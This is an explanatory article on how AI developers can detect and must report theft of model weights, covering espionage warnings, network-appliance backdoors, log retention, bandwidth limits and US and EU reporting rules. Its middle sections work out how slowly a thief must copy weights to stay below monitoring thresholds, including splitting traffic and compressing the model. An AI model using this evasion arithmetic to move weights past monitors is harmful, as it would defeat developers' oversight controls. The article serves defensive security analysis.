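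On 21 July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies and had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* describes unreleased weights and training data as high-value targets, especially for countries short of computing power. It also warns that placing commercial AI work beside government research could let a thief who targets one reach the other. Neither source shows that an agency has warned a developer about stolen weights, though both sides would have reasons to keep such a warning quiet.

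Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a more general service called Early Warning, which is free to any British organisation, including an AI developer, that registers its internet addresses and domain names. The centre collects reports of malicious activity, including some that companies can't buy, and tells members when their addresses appear in them. Like the researcher watching a server, the service relies on observed addresses, so an intruder using new equipment may never appear in its reports.

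### What the developer's own records can show

A developer can watch for theft of its model weights without knowing who the thief is or waiting for an outsider to notify it. The weights are in files on machines it controls, and a thief who works over the network has to move those files out. RAND contrasts weights, which a company can keep together on secured servers, with algorithmic insights, which are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads.

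Spies know that companies monitor their servers and laptops, so they often hide in the network equipment that connects them. Mandiant describes intruders installing BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that runs in memory, directly on network appliances, including those that let remote staff connect. These appliances have little storage, so investigators find few traces. The backdoor can survive a restart and standard clean-up work. Some intruders also use the appliances' own traffic-capture tools to read passwords in transit without accessing the servers.

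The average BRICKSTORM intrusion lasts far longer than the 90 days for which companies usually keep logs, so deleting old logs can hide a complete theft. If an intruder copied a model in the second month and stayed another ten months to collect passwords, the company would have no record of the copying when it found the intruder.

Mandiant recommends keeping logs much longer and sending them immediately to a central store, because intruders wipe logs and alter file dates on machines they control. The store should raise an alarm if a machine stops sending logs, since an intruder may have stopped them. Mandiant also advises companies to search for intruders without waiting for an alert, for example by ranking staff and programs by how often they do something and examining the rarest cases.

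Keeping network logs for years takes storage, but a company doesn't have to keep everything. Suppose 1,000 servers each contact 1,000 destinations a day, and the company records one 100-byte line a day for each pair with the amount of data sent. Those records take up 100 megabytes a day, or about 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick. Years later, they would still show how much data each server sent to each destination, though not what the data contained.

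### Copying a model slowly

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it at one gigabit a second, a common speed for an office connection, takes about 2.2 hours, though a thief could copy it much more slowly.

| Time taken | Average speed needed | Amount sent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 hours | 1,000 megabits a second | All of it in one session |
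| 1 day | 93 megabits a second | 1,000 gigabytes |
| 30 days | 3.1 megabits a second | 33 gigabytes |
| 122 days (median for espionage cases) | 0.76 megabits a second | 8.2 gigabytes |
| 393 days (average for BRICKSTORM) | 0.24 megabits a second | 2.5 gigabytes |

The 122-day copy needs less bandwidth than a typical video call. An alarm set at 100 megabits a second would miss everything below the first row of the table. The developer also has to add up the volume sent over months and across all destinations, because a thief can split 8.2 gigabytes a day among 100 addresses, sending only 82 megabytes to each.

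Adding up works only if the normal traffic is small or steady enough. If a thief sends d gigabytes a day, the excess after n days is n × d. The ordinary ups and downs of n days partly cancel, so if they are independent and have a standard deviation of σ a day, their total has a standard deviation of σ√n. The thief's traffic stands out by

n × d / (σ√n) = d√n / σ

standard deviations. Take a busy network whose daily traffic has a standard deviation of 500 gigabytes. At 8.2 gigabytes a day, the whole theft amounts to only 0.18 standard deviations after 122 days, and nobody could pick it out. If the weights are on a separate network with a standard deviation of 5 gigabytes, the excess reaches 4.9 standard deviations in nine days, when the thief has about 7% of the model. The calculation assumes that the developer knows what normal traffic looks like, so a thief who was already there when it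 measured would be part of the baseline.

The developer can also set a hard limit on how much data leaves the separate network. If the limit is 5 gigabytes a day, copying a terabyte takes at least 200 days. Finishing that quickly would use the whole allowance and leave no room for legitimate traffic, which staff would notice. A thief could halve the time by first compressing the model to half a byte per parameter, much as the person who leaked Mistral's model leaked a coarser copy. Encrypting the files would hide their contents but wouldn't shorten the copying, because it doesn't make them smaller.

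Anthropic described controls of this kind in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for its most capable models. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth suggests that somebody is copying a model. It called these limits preliminary and expected to lower them until a thief who had already compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. Access to the weights also requires a second person's approval. Anthropic did not claim that this standard would stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers.

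OpenAI said in June 2025 that it protected its weights with access restrictions, hardened infrastructure, controls on outbound traffic and monitoring, including systems designed to detect weight theft. Neither company published its actual limits, so outsiders can't tell whether copying the weights undetected would have to take a day or a year. Publishing the limits would help a thief choose a speed that avoids detection.

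Volume limits don't help against someone who carries out a disk, and they do little to protect smaller secrets. The 14,000 pages that Linwei Ding took from Google would be 5,000 times smaller than a terabyte of weights, at a generous estimate of 200 megabytes for text with some diagrams. A thief who can't get the weights past the limit may still be able to take the documents that explain how to train a similar model.

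An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Target's intrusion detection system raised urgent alerts before the card data left, and Google logged Ding's uploads for a year before anyone looked at the logs. An automatic block is safer in this respect, although staff with legitimate reasons to move a model will press for exceptions.

### What the law makes a developer report

Three sets of rules deal with stolen weights. They differ on whether a theft has to hurt somebody before the developer must report it.

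| Rule | Does the theft alone count? | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No, it must result in death or bodily injury | 15 days from discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, in force from January 2027 | No, it largely copies California's definition | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, safety and security chapter | Yes | 5 days for a first report |

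SB 53 covers "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. The developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. If a government laboratory copied a model and used it for translation, nobody would be injured, so the developer would have no duty to report under this provision even if it had seen the files being copied.

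The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader test. It counted theft of weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so a developer would sometimes have had to report before anyone got hurt. The amended act adopted California's approach.

Signatories of the EU code promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, expressly including exfiltration of weights. This goes further than the EU's AI Act, which defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

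The injury requirement raises the same difficulty that card fraud investigators face. Suppose a criminal uses a stolen model to plan an attack that hurts people. Before the developer has to report the theft, somebody must find out that the attacker used a model, identify which one, and establish that it was a stolen copy and not an ordinary account. If nobody traces the harm to the stolen weights, the developer may not have to report the theft.

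Treating theft alone as a reportable incident removes that obstacle, but reporting still depends on what the developer knows. The European deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so it never starts if the developer never finds the theft. If a company's monitoring catches one quiet theft in five, it will report only one in five even if it complies perfectly, and a first report filed within five days of discovery may come more than a year after the theft.

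Other parts of these rules may do more to uncover thefts. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer, and the EU code calls for hardening the interfaces through which software can reach weights, for example by limiting the rate of output. If these duties lead a developer to install monitoring that catches half of quiet thefts instead of a fifth, it can report two and a half times as many of them, even if the reporting deadline stays the same.
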